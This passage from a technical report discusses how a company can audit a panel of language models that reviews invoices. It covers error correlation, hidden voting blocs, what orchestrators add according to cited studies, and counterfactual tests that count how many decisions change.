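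*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which would make them worth 1.6 independent votes. But this is the correlation between their answers, not their errors. Five perfect models would always agree, so the same calculation would count them as one vote.

In a December 2026 study, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, but its eight reviews together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

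Wei and colleagues also asked nine AI systems to accept or reject papers based on existing reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. So nine separate systems can make the same mistake because of what they read. The conference's decision may be wrong, though, and the study's main count of missed weaknesses doesn't credit the models for problems that only they noticed.

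The company can measure its own panel by recording which components were wrong on each past invoice with a known outcome. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 questions, but the models in that study were wrong roughly a third of the time. A component that is wrong 5% of the time would make only about ten errors on 200 invoices, so the company would need many more invoices.

The average correlation between components' errors can hide a bloc, so each pair should be checked too. If three of five components, B, C and D, are identical and all other pairs are independent, three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the average is 0.3. The formula gives 2.3 effective votes, although the bloc decides every case. A cap on the combined weight of components with highly correlated errors would address this better than a cap on each component's weight.

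### When a visible centre helps

Removing every central component would have drawbacks, because a coordinator can catch errors before they reach the final answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence of this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results.

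They used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra effort coordination failures caused. By this measure, errors grew 17.2 times in the separate teams compared with a single agent, and 4.4 times in the teams with an orchestrator. The orchestrator also reduced how often teams overlooked facts they had already established, from 24.1% to 8.3%.

These figures overstate how useful the orchestrator was. Teams with an orchestrator completed 46.3% of tasks on average, more than teams whose agents worked separately (37.0%) but slightly less than a single agent (46.6%) or teams that debated without an orchestrator (47.7%). The error measure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. Since no agent compared the outputs in the teams that worked separately, the experiment mainly supports checking answers, which a group of equals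 can also do.

The benefit also depended on the task. In financial analysis, the closest of the six tasks to reviewing invoices, teams with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, debating teams 60.9% and single agents 34.9%. In a planning task set in Minecraft, single agents scored highest at 56.8%, followed by debating teams at 33.2% and teams with an orchestrator at 28.2%.

If the company wants a coordinator, it can use a component other than A. On a web research task, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for models from all three companies they tested. Teams that mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator usually did worse than all-strong teams, so a weak coordinator would probably reduce performance. The company might accept that loss to keep its strongest component from also controlling what the others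 see.

A central part is also easier to audit than a discussion in which all the components influence one another. Bandara and colleagues argue that central control makes a system more accountable. They keep every component's answer word for word alongside the final decision, so an auditor can see which answers the summariser rejected. These records improve accountability only if someone outside the summariser compares them with its decisions, because its own explanation may leave out what mattered.

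A component with an openly central role should therefore have a limited task and leave a complete record. For example, the company could let an orchestrator request missing evidence and point out contradictions while a separate program counts the votes. If the orchestrator must also decide some cases, the record should identify them.

### Counting changed decisions

The company can combine the tests described so far into one audit by changing one part of the system at a time, rerunning past cases and counting how many decisions change. The part can be a component, the summariser, the order of options, the fallback rule or a setting. The company can do this without knowing the correct decisions, but it would need confirmed outcomes to tell whether the changes were improvements.

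The first step is to rerun the unchanged system, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose 4% of decisions on 500 invoices change in the rerun, and 18% change with a different summariser. The summariser then accounts for roughly 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. The company should also break the result down by type and size of invoice, because a part that affects 2% of all decisions might still control most of the large payments.

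Replacing A with a model that makes the same mistakes will change few decisions, even if A controls them all. To measure the power of A's position, the company should force A's answer to its opposite and see whether the outcome changes too. To measure what A itself contributes, it should replace A with a real alternative model whose errors differ from A's. Removing A measures something else, because it also changes the number of votes and can create ties.

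Testing one component at a time can miss a bloc. The table shows how many majority-vote decisions would change if the company replaced components with new, independent ones. Every component, old or new, is right 70% of the time.

| Components replaced | All five originally independent | B, C and D originally always vote alike |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 0% |
| B | 11% | 12% |
| B, C and D together | 21% | 37% |

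Replacing B alone gives almost the same result in both panels, so the test would not reveal that B belongs to a bloc. The clearest sign of the bloc is that replacing A changes nothing. A company that saw only this result might conclude that it had limited A, when A, like E, actually had no power. Replacing the three similar components together shows that they hold the power.

In a related test, Kohli removed each of the nine models in turn and measured the panel's accuracy. Six of the nine removals improved it. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.1 to 2.6). Control can shift a lot while accuracy barely changes, because a new component may correct as many decisions as it spoils. The company should therefore count both the decisions a component corrects and those it spoils.

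Even if no decision changes in 300 cases, the true rate of change could be as high as about 1%, and the sample may contain no cases in which a fallback or veto matters. The company should add tied votes, missing answers and invoices on which only one component has the decisive facts. It should also repeat the audit whenever a provider updates a model, because an update can make two components that used to behave differently fail together, even if each component's weight in the decision stays the same.
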